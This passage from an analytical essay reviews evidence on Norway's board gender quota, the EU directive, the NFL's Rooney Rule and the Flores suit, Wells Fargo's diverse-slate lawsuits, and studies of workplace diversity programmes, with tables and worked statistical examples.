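The women who joined under the quota were better qualified on paper than the few who had served before it, but they had less senior experience than the men. Bertrand and colleagues combined these characteristics into an index of how likely a person was to become a director, weighting each by how well it had predicted board membership for men. By 2009–14, the gap in scores between female and male first-time directors had almost closed, partly because the new men scored lower than earlier first-time male directors had.

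Boards still had many women to choose from. In 2003, more than 5,000 Norwegian women scored at least as high on the index as the median male director, enough to fill two seats on each of 2,500 boards. Only 665 matched the top quarter of male directors. The index can't measure judgement or whether a woman wanted the job.

The evidence that the pay gap narrowed is less secure than it first appears, because women became better paid relative to men on the same board but not clearly relative to male directors as a whole. The figures cover directors' total yearly earnings from work, most of which come from their main jobs. Bertrand and colleagues found that women earned about 36% less than men of similar age and experience on the same board before the reform, and 24% less after it. These are logarithmic differences, so the exact percentages are nearer 31 and 21. But when they compared directors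 across all boards, the gap barely moved, from 26% to 25%. Among companies that had been ASAs in 2003, whatever they became later, it went from 23% to 25%.

### Women who were not on boards

A board appoints the chief executive and can influence personnel policy, so more women directors might lead to more women managers. To test this, Bertrand and colleagues used the fact that the quota forced some companies to change more than others. A company with no women on its board in 2003 had to replace about two of five directors, while a company that already had two women had to do nothing. If women directors help other women, then women's position should improve faster at the first company. The regression was

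outcome = α × (women's share of the board) + company effect + year effect

where the women's share is the part that the 2003 board predicts for each later year. Using only the predicted part removes changes that a company chose for its own reasons, such as a new chief executive who wanted more women everywhere.

The next table shows the estimated effects for an ASA that stayed under the rule and whose board went from 5% to 40% women. The last column gives the 95% range calculated from the standard errors, which is roughly the range of effects consistent with the data.

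| Outcome | Average | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-paid person is a woman | 6% | −2.5 points | −14 to +9 |
| Women among the five best-paid | 0.6 | −0.13 | −0.42 to +0.16 |
| Female staff who are in the company's top tenth by pay | 4% | −1.0 points | −2.3 to +0.2 |
| Female staff who are in the company's top quarter by pay | 11% | −2.5 points | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Women's share of all staff | 36% | −0.6 points | −5.1 to +4.0 |

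None of the estimates is positive, but the first row doesn't rule out a large success. The chance that a woman was the best-paid person could have more than doubled, from 6% to 15%, without the study detecting it. There were only a few hundred companies with one top earner each, and few of those top earners changed in any year. "No detectable effect" on chief executives therefore means the effect is unknown.

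The rows on women in the upper pay brackets are more informative. The estimates rule out all but a tiny improvement, and the one for the top quarter shows a clear decline. That decline is weaker, and no longer distinguishable from zero, when the researchers group each ASA with the companies it controls. They could not explain the decline, but they cite a Spanish study in which recruitment committees with more women were less likely to choose women. The quota does not seem to have helped women in middle management within a few years, but it would be rash to conclude that it hurt them.

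Bertrand and colleagues also looked at women who resembled directors but did not sit on boards. In each of four years from 1993 to 2008, they took the half per cent of people aged 35 to 55 who were most likely to become directors and followed them for five years. In the earliest group, women who never joined a board earned about 14% less than comparable men. In the group after the reform, the gap was one point smaller, with a margin of about eight points either way, so a substantial improvement is again possible. But slightly less qualified women, whom the quota was less likely to affect, made small gains over the same period, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement at the very top to the quota.

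The earnings gap with men narrowed for young women with graduate business degrees, but not clearly because of the quota. In their fourth and fifth years of observation, the gap was 30% for the 1990s cohort and about 10 points smaller for the 2009–13 cohort. It also shrank by 7 points among science graduates, who rarely become directors, and the difference between the two declines is within the margin of error. Women's share of graduate business degrees did not rise. In a 2013 survey answered by 763 students at the Norwegian School of Economics, about 70% of the women thought the quota improved their chances of a top executive job, but fewer than 10% said it had made them keener to get a business degree.

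The law's small reach may explain much of this, since ASAs and the companies they control employed only about 5% of Norwegian workers. Seven years is also a short time to get from a first job to a boardroom. Bertrand and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis after another decade.

### Companies that left the rule

Of the 581 ASAs in 2003, only 186 were still ASAs in 2008. Another 194 still existed but had changed their legal form, and the rest had gone bankrupt, merged or otherwise disappeared. Bøhren and Staubo, who excluded financial companies, also found that about half of the survivors had changed form. The share of women on boards depends on which companies are counted. By Bertrand and colleagues' counts, women held 43% of board positions in ASAs over 2009–14. In the companies that had been ASAs in 2003, including those that had changed form, women held 30%.

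Researchers disagree about how many companies left because of the quota. Bøhren and Staubo think it was a major cause. The number of ASAs fell sharply relative to similar companies in Denmark and Sweden, which had no quota, and the companies that left had fewer women on their boards (10%, compared with 20% at those that stayed). Eckbo and colleagues object that the comparison of boards is misleading. Women's share rose everywhere from year to year, so a company that left in 2004 would be expected to have fewer women than one still present in 2009. When they compared companies within the same year, they found no significant link between a shortage of women and leaving. Their estimate still suggested more exits where the shortage was larger, but it was too imprecise to settle the question.

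Bertrand and colleagues avoided the timing problem by measuring every board in 2003. Companies with no women on their boards that year were about 20 percentage points more likely to have left the ASA form by 2008. The difference appeared mainly among boards with more than five members, for no obvious reason.

The dates of the exits also suggest that the quota had some effect. Eckbo and colleagues count 156 unlisted, non-financial ASAs that became private companies between 2002 and 2009 for no recorded reason. These conversions equalled 7 to 9% of the unlisted ASAs at the start of each year from 2002 to 2005. The rate rose to 16% in 2006 and 18% in 2007, the two years that companies had to comply, then fell to 10% in 2008 and 8% in 2009. Had it stayed at 9%, about two dozen fewer companies would have left. That is a rough minimum, since some companies may have left earlier in anticipation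 of the rule. Others would have left anyway, because a company that had given up plans to list had little reason to remain an ASA.

Companies' own explanations for changing legal form do not help much in judging the quota's effect. The management professor Cathrine Seierstad says in Kjønnsforskning.no's *Gender quotas on corporate boards* (2023) that few companies named the quota as their main reason, but a company has good reasons not to name it publicly.

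Listed companies differ because they could not give up the ASA form without leaving the stock exchange. *The Changing of the Boards* (Ahern and Dittmar, 2012) treated many delistings as attempts to escape the rule. According to its figures, as quoted by Bertrand and colleagues, 46% of listed companies without women directors had delisted by 2009, against 31% of the others. Eckbo and colleagues searched the news about each company and found that every delisting followed a takeover, merger or bankruptcy. It seems unlikely that many owners sold a company to avoid appointing two women. The number of listed ASAs rose during the transition.

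Norway has since made the quota harder to avoid. It extended the quota to AS companies in 2024, according to *Den norske styrekvoteringen* (Eckbo and Ødegaard, 2026). The 2023 proposal covered between 10,000 and 25,000 of the largest AS companies, 3 to 7% of the total. Seierstad did not expect many of them to restructure to avoid it.

### The "golden skirts"

Companies could also have met the quota by sharing a few women among many boards. Norwegians called women with many directorships "golden skirts". *California Considering Mandating All Corp. Boards Have at Least One Woman*, an article from the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA, cites a 2011 paper's finding that 21 women held more than three board seats, compared with nine men. Seierstad and Opsahl, in *For the Few Not the Many*, found that the law had created a small elite of women who ranked among the most influential directors.

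This elite existed but was small, and the quota mostly brought in new people. There were 581 women on ASA boards in 2008, so 21 would be fewer than 4% of them. Eckbo and colleagues found that over two thirds of directors of either sex held only one seat, counting ASAs and the largest private companies, and that the distribution of seats was similar for men and women. Women for Media's *Women on Board*, which summarises a 2010 report by Aagoth Storvik and Mari Teigen, reports that male directors typically held more seats.

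### Did the quota lower company value?

The best-known claim about the law is that it cost shareholders a great deal of money. Ahern and Dittmar found that over the five trading days around Gabrielsen's interview of 22 February 2002, shares in 94 listed companies fell by an average of 2.6% relative to American companies in the same industries. Companies with all-male boards did 3.5 percentage points worse than the others. Over the following years, Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, fell by 20% or more at companies with all-male boards. Ahern and Dittmar attributed the loss to younger and less experienced directors.

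Eckbo and colleagues reproduced the share-price fall almost exactly but disputed what it meant. The five-day window included Gabrielsen's retraction, which appeared in the press on Saturday 23 February. Prices hardly moved on the Friday, when a quota became more likely, but fell by 2% on the Monday, after the retraction had made one less likely. So by Ahern and Dittmar's own method, investors seem to have been disappointed that there would be no quota.

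The more important correction removes that result as well. Ahern and Dittmar treated the 94 share prices as 94 separate pieces of evidence, but shares on one exchange tend to rise and fall together. If each pair of shares has a correlation ρ, the true standard error of the average is larger than the assumed one by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 94 companies and ρ = 0.10, a typical figure for Oslo, the factor is √10.3, or about 3.2. After this correction, neither the five-day fall nor any single day's movement is distinguishable from ordinary fluctuation. Eckbo and colleagues also checked four later announcements about the law. Only one coincided with a significant change, a rise on 8 March 2002, the day parliament approved a large gas field. Foreign oil companies listed in Oslo, which the quota did not cover, also rose that day.

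The long-run dispute is about whether a company's 2002 board is a fair way to isolate the effect of the quota. Companies with women directors in 2002 were larger, and large companies got through the financial crisis better. The fall in Q appears only in 2008. It stops being significant if the analysis leaves out five government-controlled companies, which had good access to capital, or uses the boards of 2001, before some companies had started to adjust. Bertrand and colleagues borrowed Ahern and Dittmar's method to study women's careers, so the same objection could apply to their results. They checked whether companies with more and fewer women had been on similar paths before the reform, and found that this was true for most outcomes.

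The claim of a 20% loss does not hold after these corrections. Eckbo and colleagues call the cost negligible, which is harder to support. If the errors are three times larger than Ahern and Dittmar thought, a real loss of 2 or 3% would be undetectable too. Another paper by Bøhren and Staubo, *Mandatory gender balance and board independence*, still associates the quota with lower company value. It finds that the average share of independent directors rose from 46% to 67%, because women were more often outsiders, and argues that small, young companies need insiders' advice.

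Eckbo and Ødegaard argue that a company that feared losing a fifth of its value could have kept all its experienced men and added a couple of directors for a tiny fraction of that cost. Nearly all listed companies replaced men with women instead. This is persuasive evidence against a huge loss, at least one that owners could foresee. They also report that after the quota, though not before, investors reacted to women directors' purchases of their own company's shares at least as strongly as to men's, which suggests that investors thought the women knew the business.

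### The European Union's version

The European Union adopted its own rule, Directive 2022/2381, in November 2022. A 2013 draft had set a 2020 deadline, but the final directive gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill at least 40% of non-executive board seats, or 33% of all board seats, with members of the under-represented sex. The directive is less strict than the Norwegian law but goes further than the voluntary pledges common in the United States. A company that misses the target must choose directors by clear criteria set in advance and normally prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified. Each country sets its own penalties, such as fines or cancelling an appointment, and countries that already had effective rules could keep them.

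Women held 23% of the board seats at the largest listed companies in the European Union in 2016 and about a third by 2024. The 2024 average was close to the lower of the directive's two thresholds, but countries differed widely, and the average doesn't show how many companies meet either threshold. Companies report to national authorities once a year, so a full count for the 2026 deadline may take some time. The directive covers only listed companies, and in Norway these rarely delisted to avoid the quota. Weak penalties could be a bigger problem than delisting, because Norway's companies reached only 17% while compliance was voluntary.

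## Interview quotas in the National Football League and at Wells Fargo

Norway's quota required boards to have a minimum share of women. American employers generally may not hire by quota, so those that wanted more women or minority staff often adopted a diverse slate rule, which governs who is interviewed but not who is hired. The best-known such rule is the National Football League's, which many companies copied, including the bank Wells Fargo. In 2022 both the league and the bank faced lawsuits alleging that they had interviewed candidates for jobs they had already decided to give to someone else.

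### The Rooney Rule

The National Football League (NFL) is an association of 32 privately owned teams. Each team's head coach directs an offensive and a defensive coordinator, and below them are position coaches, who each train one group of players, such as the quarterbacks. In 2003, the league adopted the Rooney Rule, which required a team with a vacancy for head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule is named after Dan Rooney, the owner of the Pittsburgh Steelers, who chaired the league's diversity committee. The league adopted it after teams had fired two Black head coaches, Tony Dungy and Dennis Green, despite strong records, as KTVU's *Florida AG warns NFL* (2026) recounts. Two lawyers, Johnnie Cochran and Cyrus Mehri, had also commissioned a 2002 analysis, which concluded that teams treated minority candidates unfairly.

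The league has since extended the rule. Teams must now interview at least two minority candidates for head coach, general manager and coordinator, and at least one for quarterbacks coach (Maaddi, 2026, *Florida attorney general issues investigative subpoena to the NFL*). The league also went beyond interviews. It told each team to employ a woman or a minority coach as an offensive assistant. It gave extra picks in the draft of new players to teams whose minority staff other teams hired as head coaches or general managers. It also ran an "accelerator" that introduced promising staff to team owners.

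A team can follow the Rooney Rule every year without ever hiring a minority coach, but critics and news reports sometimes describe interview rules as hiring quotas. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sent the league a warning in March 2026 and a subpoena in May, and spoke of "discriminatory hiring quotas". The league replied that the rule imposes no such quotas and does not let teams consider race or sex when they choose a coach. Uthmeier (2026) answers that the rule's purpose was to influence that choice, since the league's website gave its aim as increasing the number of minorities hired. The charge of a hiring quota fits the offensive-assistant programme better, because that programme, which the league says it has ended, did require a hire.

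After Uthmeier's first letter, the league rewrote its website and now describes the rule as meant to ensure that teams identify and consider qualified candidates "from a wide range of backgrounds". This changes how one would judge the rule, because an interview count is a weak proxy for the number of minority coaches hired but comes quite close to measuring whether teams considered minority candidates, provided that the interviews were genuine.

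### Head coaches since 2003

The number of minority head coaches has gone up and down since the rule began. The figures below come from American Economic Association (2021) for 2003, from Treasury & Risk (2022) and New America's *The Rooney Rule Didn't Solve the NFL's Hiring Issues* (2022) for 2018 and 2022, and from Associated Press counts for later years.

| When | Head coaches of colour | Of whom Black |
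|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3 | – |
| End of the 2018 season | 8 | – |
| March 2022 | 5 | 2 |
| Start of the 2024 season | 9 | 6 |
| 2026 season | at least 4 | 3 |

The nine coaches at the start of the 2024 season were the most in the league's history, according to GW Today's *GW School of Business Research Examines Effectiveness of NFL's Rooney Rule* (2024). The number of Black head coaches halved over the next two years, so calling the rule a slow success in 2024 would have been premature.

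Ten teams looked for a head coach in the 2026 hiring cycle. The league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, said in February that he believed all ten had interviewed more than the required two minority candidates, according to Steinbach's *NFL to Reevaluate Rooney Rule After One Minority Coach Hired This Cycle*. None hired a Black coach. The only minority candidate hired was Robert Saleh, a coach of Lebanese descent who went to the Tennessee Titans. According to the Associated Press' *Goodell*, this was the fifth cycle since 2003 with no Black hires, and only one of the other four, in 2013, had more than five vacancies (it had eight).

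One bad year is weak evidence, though. New America counts 18 Black hires for 121 vacancies between 2003 and March 2022, or 15%. If each vacancy independently had a 15% chance of going to a Black coach, the probability that none of ten vacancies would is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. So a year like 2026 could easily happen even if nothing had got worse. The 15% over nearly two decades is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show what the figure would have been without the rule.

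### Did the rule help?

The best evidence that it did comes from DuBois (2016), in *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring*. The share of minority head coaches rose around 2003, but racial attitudes were changing too and might have raised it anyway. DuBois therefore compared head coaches with two groups that the rule did not cover at the time, NFL coordinators and head coaches of college teams:

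effect = (change among NFL head coaches) − (change in the comparison group)

The minority share in the comparison groups rose gradually, with no jump when the rule began. After the rule, a minority candidate was 19 to 21% more likely to fill a head-coach vacancy, depending on the comparison group, according to Oxford University Press's *"Soft" affirmative action in the National Football League* (2016). If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, it is small in absolute terms. If minority candidates had filled 12 of every 100 vacancies before the rule, they would fill 14 or 15 after it. An increase of 20 percentage points seems unlikely, because Black coaches filled only 15% of vacancies in total.

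The comparison with coordinators has a weakness, because teams often promote coordinators to head coach. Each time they promote a Black coordinator, the minority share rises among head coaches and falls among coordinators, so the gap between the two groups widens by more than the rise among head coaches alone. Promotions can't explain the whole estimate, however, because it was nearly the same when college coaches were the comparison group.

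*Racial Disparity in Leadership* (Rider, Wade and colleagues, 2023) followed more than 1,300 NFL coaches from 1985 to 2015. Among coaches with similar jobs, playing backgrounds and team results, white assistants were promoted at higher rates both before and after 2003. White coaches were almost twice as likely as coaches of colour to rise to coordinator, the job from which about 79% of new head coaches came, according to GW School of Business (2023). The gap arose at this step, since among coaches who already held the same position, white coaches were no more likely than others to become head coach.

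Suppose there are 100 white and 100 Black position coaches, and teams promote 20 of the white coaches and 10 of the Black coaches to coordinator. If a tenth of the coordinators of each race later become head coaches, there will be two new white head coaches for every Black one, even though that last step treated both groups equally. An interview rule for head coaches applies too late to affect most of this gap. To close it at the last step, teams would have to promote Black coordinators at twice the rate of white ones.

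Rider and colleagues also ran simulations in which new coaches of every race started in equally promising jobs. The racial gap at the top persisted as long as teams went on rewarding similar coaches differently early in their careers. Wade recommended applying the rule to the lower-level jobs where most coaches begin, but doubted that this or any other measure would close the gap until teams promoted equally good coaches at equal rates. The league's later rules for coordinators and quarterbacks coaches partly do what Wade recommended, but the study's data end in 2015, too early to test them.

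Rider is blunter than DuBois about the original rule. "We can't say the Rooney Rule has made any difference," Rider told Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, adding that the number of minority head coaches would have grown without it. Neither study supports a large effect, and both may be partly right. With about six vacancies a year, a rule that changed the result of one search every few years would be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

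An interview rule could backfire. The American Economic Association describes a theoretical model by the economists Daniel Fershtman and Alessandro Pavan in which adding more minority candidates to the interview list can make it less likely that one gets the job. This can happen when employers find minority candidates harder to judge accurately, even if the candidates are just as good and the recruiters are unbiased. Nobody has shown that NFL owners behave this way.

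### Brian Flores and the New York Giants

In January 2022 the Miami Dolphins fired their head coach, Brian Flores, who is Black. The New York Giants interviewed Flores for their head coach vacancy on 27 January. By then, Flores had received text messages from Bill Belichick, the New England Patriots coach and a former boss, who had apparently confused him with another candidate, Brian Daboll. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) said in an opinion column that the texts showed Belichick knew the Giants had already settled on Daboll, who is white. The Giants interviewed another Black coach, Leslie Frazier, on 28 January and later hired Daboll.

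Flores sued the league and three of its teams on 1 February 2022 and soon added three more teams. Flores alleges that teams interviewed Black coaches they had no intention of hiring. The league and the teams dispute this, and no court has ruled on it. Even if Flores is right, the Giants complied with the rule, because it required only interviews.

Gottlieb, one of Flores's lawyers, told the ABA Journal that teams sometimes hold sham interviews before they have chosen anyone, when they have already ruled out the candidate and want only to "check the box". This would be much harder to prove than the claim about the Giants, because there would be no earlier hiring decision to find.

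The complaint is common among coaches. ESPN's reporters spoke to more than 20 of them for *'I don't want to be the Rooney'* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026), which reports that coaches consider the rule rigged against them. Commissioner Goodell rejects this. He said in February that teams would deny treating interviews as a box to tick, and that giving them more time to interview had opened doors for more candidates. An interview that doesn't lead to a job can still be useful if the owner remembers the candidate the following year. But that should eventually lead to more minority head coaches, and so far their number hasn't risen steadily.

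### Wells Fargo's Diverse Search Requirement

Other employers adopted versions of the Rooney Rule, and some investors began to check whether a company had one. Wells Fargo introduced a strict version in 2020. For most US jobs paying $100,000 or more, at least half of the interviewees had to come from listed under-represented groups. As in football, the rule did not cover hiring, so a manager could interview two women and two men for every job and hire only men. Some reports made it sound as if the rule did cover hiring. Law360's *SEB Investment Management AB et al v. Wells Fargo & Company*, a summary of the case, described interviews held "to meet diversity quotas".

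In June 2022 a shareholder sued Wells Fargo. According to HR Dive, the suit alleged that managers had interviewed people for jobs that were already filled or for which they were not qualified. Kessler Topaz's *Court Approves $85 Million Settlement in Wells Fargo Diversity Hiring Suit* (2026), a notice from the investors' lawyers, calls these "fake" interviews that let the bank claim it was following its own policy. The bank denied wrongdoing.

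The investors claimed that Wells Fargo had misled them by promoting its interview policy, and that its share price fell when the truth came out. Their suit did not allege discrimination, and it depended on the gap between what the bank said in public and what it did. Many companies that have not been sued have the same gap. If Wells Fargo had run the same interviews without advertising the policy, these investors would have had little to sue over.

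Other shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered normally goes to the company. They alleged that the directors had failed to oversee hiring and lending, including allegedly discriminatory lending. That settlement therefore should not be attributed entirely to sham interviews.

Both suits ended in settlements, which Judge Trina Thompson approved in May 2026.

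| Suit | Amount | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' class action, approved 21 May | $85 million | People who invested between February 2021 and June 2022, after lawyers' fees of more than $21 million |
| Derivative suit, approved 15 May | $110 million | $100 million for mortgage help to low- and moderate-income borrowers or areas; $10 million from the directors' insurance to the bank |

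None of the $85 million is for the people who allegedly sat through the interviews. It compensates for a fall in the share price, so it is weak evidence of how many interviews were shams.

A settlement also does not establish that the allegations were true. In *In re Wells Fargo & Company Hiring Practices Derivative Litigation* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether the derivative settlement was fair to shareholders and free of collusion. The court said the shareholders faced a serious risk of losing, because failure of oversight is among the hardest claims to win against a director. Their lawyers had reviewed about 1.5 million pages of documents and taken part in 16 depositions. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo's $85 Million Accord With Investors Gets Final Nod* (2026) reports that the investors settled only months before trial. A trial might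 have shown how common the alleged interviews were.

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, had opened inquiries in 2022. According to Dale (2024), the bank disclosed in February 2024 that both had closed without enforcement action. The closures count in the bank's favour, but they don't establish that the interviews were genuine, because a company can hold pointless interviews without committing a crime or materially misleading investors. The public record contains detailed allegations, a denial, two closed inquiries and two settlements, but no ruling on whether managers held interviews for jobs they had already filled.

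### How full compliance can change four hires

A hypothetical company fills 100 well-paid jobs in a year and requires that half of the people interviewed for each job come from listed groups. For 60 of the jobs, the manager has picked someone before the interviews start, and the other 40 are open. Without the rule, 30% of hires in each set would come from the listed groups. In the open jobs, the rule raises this to 40%, because managers meet good candidates they would otherwise have missed.

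| | Already decided | Open | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Jobs that comply with the interview rule | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Hires from the listed groups without the rule | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Hires from the listed groups with the rule | 18 | 16 | 34 |

The company reports 100% compliance, and four hires change. In general, if *N* is the number of jobs, *d* the share decided in advance, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of hiring from the listed groups without and with the rule, then

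extra hires = *N* × (1 − *d*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

which here is 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4. Compliance would also be 100% if no job had been decided in advance, when the rule would change ten hires, and if all of them had, when it would change none. The compliance figure does not depend on *d* at all, so publishing it more often or checking it more carefully would not help.

In this example, the rule raises hiring from the listed groups by a third in the jobs where managers were still deciding. But if the company interviews four people for each job, it interviews 200 people from the listed groups in a year, and 102 of them waste their time on a job that the company has already decided to give to someone else. So do 78 people from outside the groups. This is the kind of damage that Campbell warned about. The company would gain more by deciding fewer jobs in advance than by interviewing a fifth candidate.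 Goodell's extra time for interviews could therefore help if teams use it to keep an open mind for longer.

### Records that could expose a sham interview

The problem probably would not show up in the hiring totals alone. A rise from 30 to 34 hires in 100 is well within normal year-to-year variation. To distinguish chance from a real rise from 30% to 34%, even by the usual loose standard of two standard errors, the company would need more than 1,000 hires before the rule and as many after it. A large bank might have that many, but the NFL, at six head-coach vacancies a year, would need well over a century.

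The hiring rate among people interviewed is more revealing. At the invented company, 34 of the 200 interviewees from the listed groups got a job (17%), compared with 66 of the 200 others (33%). But sham interviews don't explain the whole gap, because the rates are still 20% and 30% in the 40 open jobs, where nobody held one. The rule increases interviews of people from the listed groups proportionally more than it increases hires, so their hiring rate falls even when managers are sincere. A low rate is a reason to look closer, particularly at a manager who has interviewed dozens of people from the listed groups and hired none, but it doesn't prove that the interviews were shams.

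Goodell's statement about the 2026 cycle allows a rough version of this check. If all ten teams exceeded two minority interviews, they held at least 30 and made one hire, a rate of at most about 3%. Whether that is low depends on how many interviews white candidates had for the other nine jobs, which Goodell did not give. If they had 90, their rate was 10%, and if they had 270, it was the same 3%. The league could publish both counts without naming anyone. In *The Rooney Suggestion*, Smith and Lasker complain that it issues no public compliance or audit reports. That gap in the record is real, although DeMaurice Smith, who led the players' union for 14 years, is hardly a neutral observer of the league's owners.

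An auditor could separate the 60 jobs from the 40 directly by comparing the interview dates with the date of the decision, as shown by when the manager requested a salary, drafted an offer or told the successful candidate. This would miss the cases Gottlieb describes, in which a manager has ruled someone out but not yet chosen anyone else. It would also miss interviews of unqualified people for jobs that were still open, the other allegation against Wells Fargo. To find those, an auditor would have to compare the candidates' applications with the job requirements.

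Managers would also learn to fill in the date later. Like the police officers in Campbell's example, they could put off the paperwork for a job until the interviews were over. Messages that people sent each other at the time are the hardest evidence to alter afterwards, especially if someone outside the organisation holds them. Flores's claim against the Giants rests largely on texts that Belichick sent by mistake, which no compliance form would have contained.

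Messages are also easy to lose. Kaplan (2026), in *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents*, reports that the league no longer has phone data from 2018 to September 2022 for Troy Vincent, its head of football operations. The league says it lost the data when it moved Vincent to a different make of phone. It also remotely wiped the phone of Jonathan Beane, who oversees its diversity strategy, both times Beane lost it while travelling. Flores's lawyers say the losses are "not random", because they cover the weeks around Flores's firing and the filing of the suit. The league says it is doing what it can to recover the messages, and has identified 35 people Vincent communicated with. Vincent and Beane work for the league, not a team, so their texts would more likely show what the league knew about sham interviews than when the Giants chose Daboll. The two sides have until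 8 January 2027 to finish gathering evidence.

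## Mentoring and assigned responsibility in 708 American workplaces

An interview rule relies on the managers it tries to restrain, because they hold the interviews and fill in the forms. Some employers instead have others, such as a diversity manager or a committee, monitor the managers' results. Others try to change managers' attitudes through training, or offer mentoring to women and minority staff. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used three decades of records to compare these approaches, which employers had adopted with very little evidence that any of them worked.

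### Comparing each workplace with itself

The three sociologists drew a random sample of private workplaces from the EEO-1 files and telephoned their personnel departments, 67% of which took part. The typical interviewee was a personnel manager with 11 years in the organisation. Interviewers asked which programmes the workplace had ever used, and when it had started and dropped each one. The researchers then matched the answers to each workplace's EEO-1 reports for 1971 to 2002, which left 708 workplaces with a median of 25 years of data.

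The study covered seven programmes. Three made somebody responsible for results: an affirmative action plan with yearly goals and a responsible official, a committee or task force drawn from several departments, and full-time diversity staff. Two aimed to reduce managers' bias, through diversity training and through performance evaluations that score managers on diversity. The last two aimed to reduce isolation, through networking groups for women or minority staff and through mentoring, which pairs an aspiring manager with a senior one.

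Employers who set up a task force may have been friendlier to women all along, so simply comparing workplaces with and without one would mislead. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × programme + workplace effect + year effect + controls

Here *p* is a group's share of managers a year later, and "programme" is 1 in years when the workplace had the programme and 0 otherwise. The workplace effect accounts for anything that stays constant at a workplace, such as its industry. The year effect accounts for changes common to all workplaces, which matters because white women's share of managers rose from 16% to 26% over the period. The controls include size, lawsuits and the make-up of the local workforce.

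The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds that a manager belongs to the group. For small groups, the odds are almost the same as the share. If Black women are 1.4% of managers, the odds are 0.0142. A 27% increase raises the odds to 0.0180, a share of 1.8%.

### The estimates for each programme

The table shows the published coefficients as percentage changes in the odds, averaged over all the years a workplace had the programme. "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

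| Programme | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | +1% (n.s.) | +4% |
| Committee or task force | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | 39% | 0% (n.s.) | −6% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | 19% | +6% | −3% (n.s.) | −8% |
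| Networking | 19% | +8% | +1% (n.s.) | −9% |
| Mentoring | 11% | 0% (n.s.) | +24% | +4% (n.s.) |

Only committees and diversity staff were followed by gains for all three groups. Training, the most popular programme after the affirmative action plan, was followed by no significant gain for any of them. White women gained more with each extra programme, but Black managers' gains depended more on which programmes the employer had than on how many.

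The gains for Black managers amounted to few people. The average workplace in the sample had about 700 employees, including roughly 87 managers. A committee raised Black women's share of managers from 1.4% to 1.8%, or about one additional Black woman for every three workplaces. It raised white women's share from 23.0% to 26.2%, or nearly three more people per workplace. Kalev and colleagues say that these programmes alone will not noticeably change the makeup of management soon.

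### Why it helped to make someone answerable

Kalev and colleagues explain the pattern with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an organisation pursues a special goal only if it appoints specialists to pursue it. When everyone is responsible for diversity, department heads with production and budget targets tend to go on as before. For example, universities now advertise academic jobs openly, but heads of department still ask their friends for names.

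A diversity manager can interrupt this habit by asking questions. One at a Massachusetts electronics company told researchers, "I would keep asking—why this person, why not that person?" Laboratory experiments suggest that people show less bias when they expect to explain a decision. A committee may work somewhat differently, by giving people from several departments a share in the goal.

Having someone in charge also seemed to improve the other programmes. At workplaces without a plan, committee or diversity staff, mentoring was followed by a 4% fall in the odds for Black women, which could be chance. At workplaces with one of the three, it was followed by a 35% rise. Training was associated with a 6% fall for white women at workplaces with none of the three and a 7% rise at those with one. Networking was associated with a fall for Black men in both groups, but the fall was 16% at workplaces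 with none of the three and 5% at those with one.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence that responsibility helps on its own. Only four of the 12 combinations of programme and group improved significantly. That is more than chance would usually produce, but only about 80 workplaces had a mentoring programme by 2002, and splitting them leaves small samples. The combined category also consists largely of affirmative action plans, the weakest of the three structures.

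### Rules that backfire

Many employers tried to prevent discrimination by giving managers less discretion. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) tested three such rules with nearly the same data, from 816 workplaces. After employers introduced job tests for management posts, the share of managers fell for six of the seven groups studied, including by about 10% for Black men and 9% for Black women. Grievance procedures, which let staff challenge discrimination, were followed by declines of about 8% and 5% for these two groups. After employers introduced performance ratings, the share of managers who were white women fell by 6%, and no other group's share changed significantly.

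Dobbin and colleagues think managers resist being controlled. In the 1950s, white managers at the Swift meatpacking company told Black workers they had failed a test that no one had scored, then promoted white workers who had not taken one. Staff who file complaints often report retaliation. But the researchers could not observe resistance in their data, and a badly designed test could keep Black candidates out even if every manager applied it honestly.

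Programmes did better when employers asked managers to help. Special recruitment of women, for example by sending managers to women's colleges, was followed by increases of roughly 10% for most under-represented groups. Openness about vacancies and promotion also helped some groups. When employers posted all vacancies internally, the shares of white and Hispanic women rose. Written job ladders, which show who is eligible for promotion to each job, were followed by gains for Black men and for Asian men and women.

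The harm from tests and ratings depended heavily on oversight. In workplaces with neither a diversity manager nor a federal contract, job tests were followed by declines of 10 to 17% in the shares of all seven groups. These declines disappeared in workplaces with a federal contract, which made an inspection possible. With a diversity manager, they disappeared for everyone except Black men and women. Oversight improved the results of grievance procedures less consistently. In workplaces with a diversity manager, these procedures were followed by a rise in the share of Black men but declines in the shares of white women, Hispanic women and Asian men. Committees, the most successful programme in the 2006 study, did not change the effects of these rules.

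Training results also varied with federal oversight and course content. At workplaces without a federal contract, the odds fell 9% for white women and 11% for Black women after training. At contractors, they rose 11% for white women and 9% for Black men. Most of the courses for managers were compulsory, and 80% covered the law. In *Getting to Diversity*, Dobbin and Kalev (2022) separated compulsory legal courses from compulsory courses about cultural inclusion. After the legal courses, the odds fell 11% for white women, 13% for Black women and 5% for Black men. After the cultural courses, they rose 11% for Black men and did not change significantly for white or Black women.

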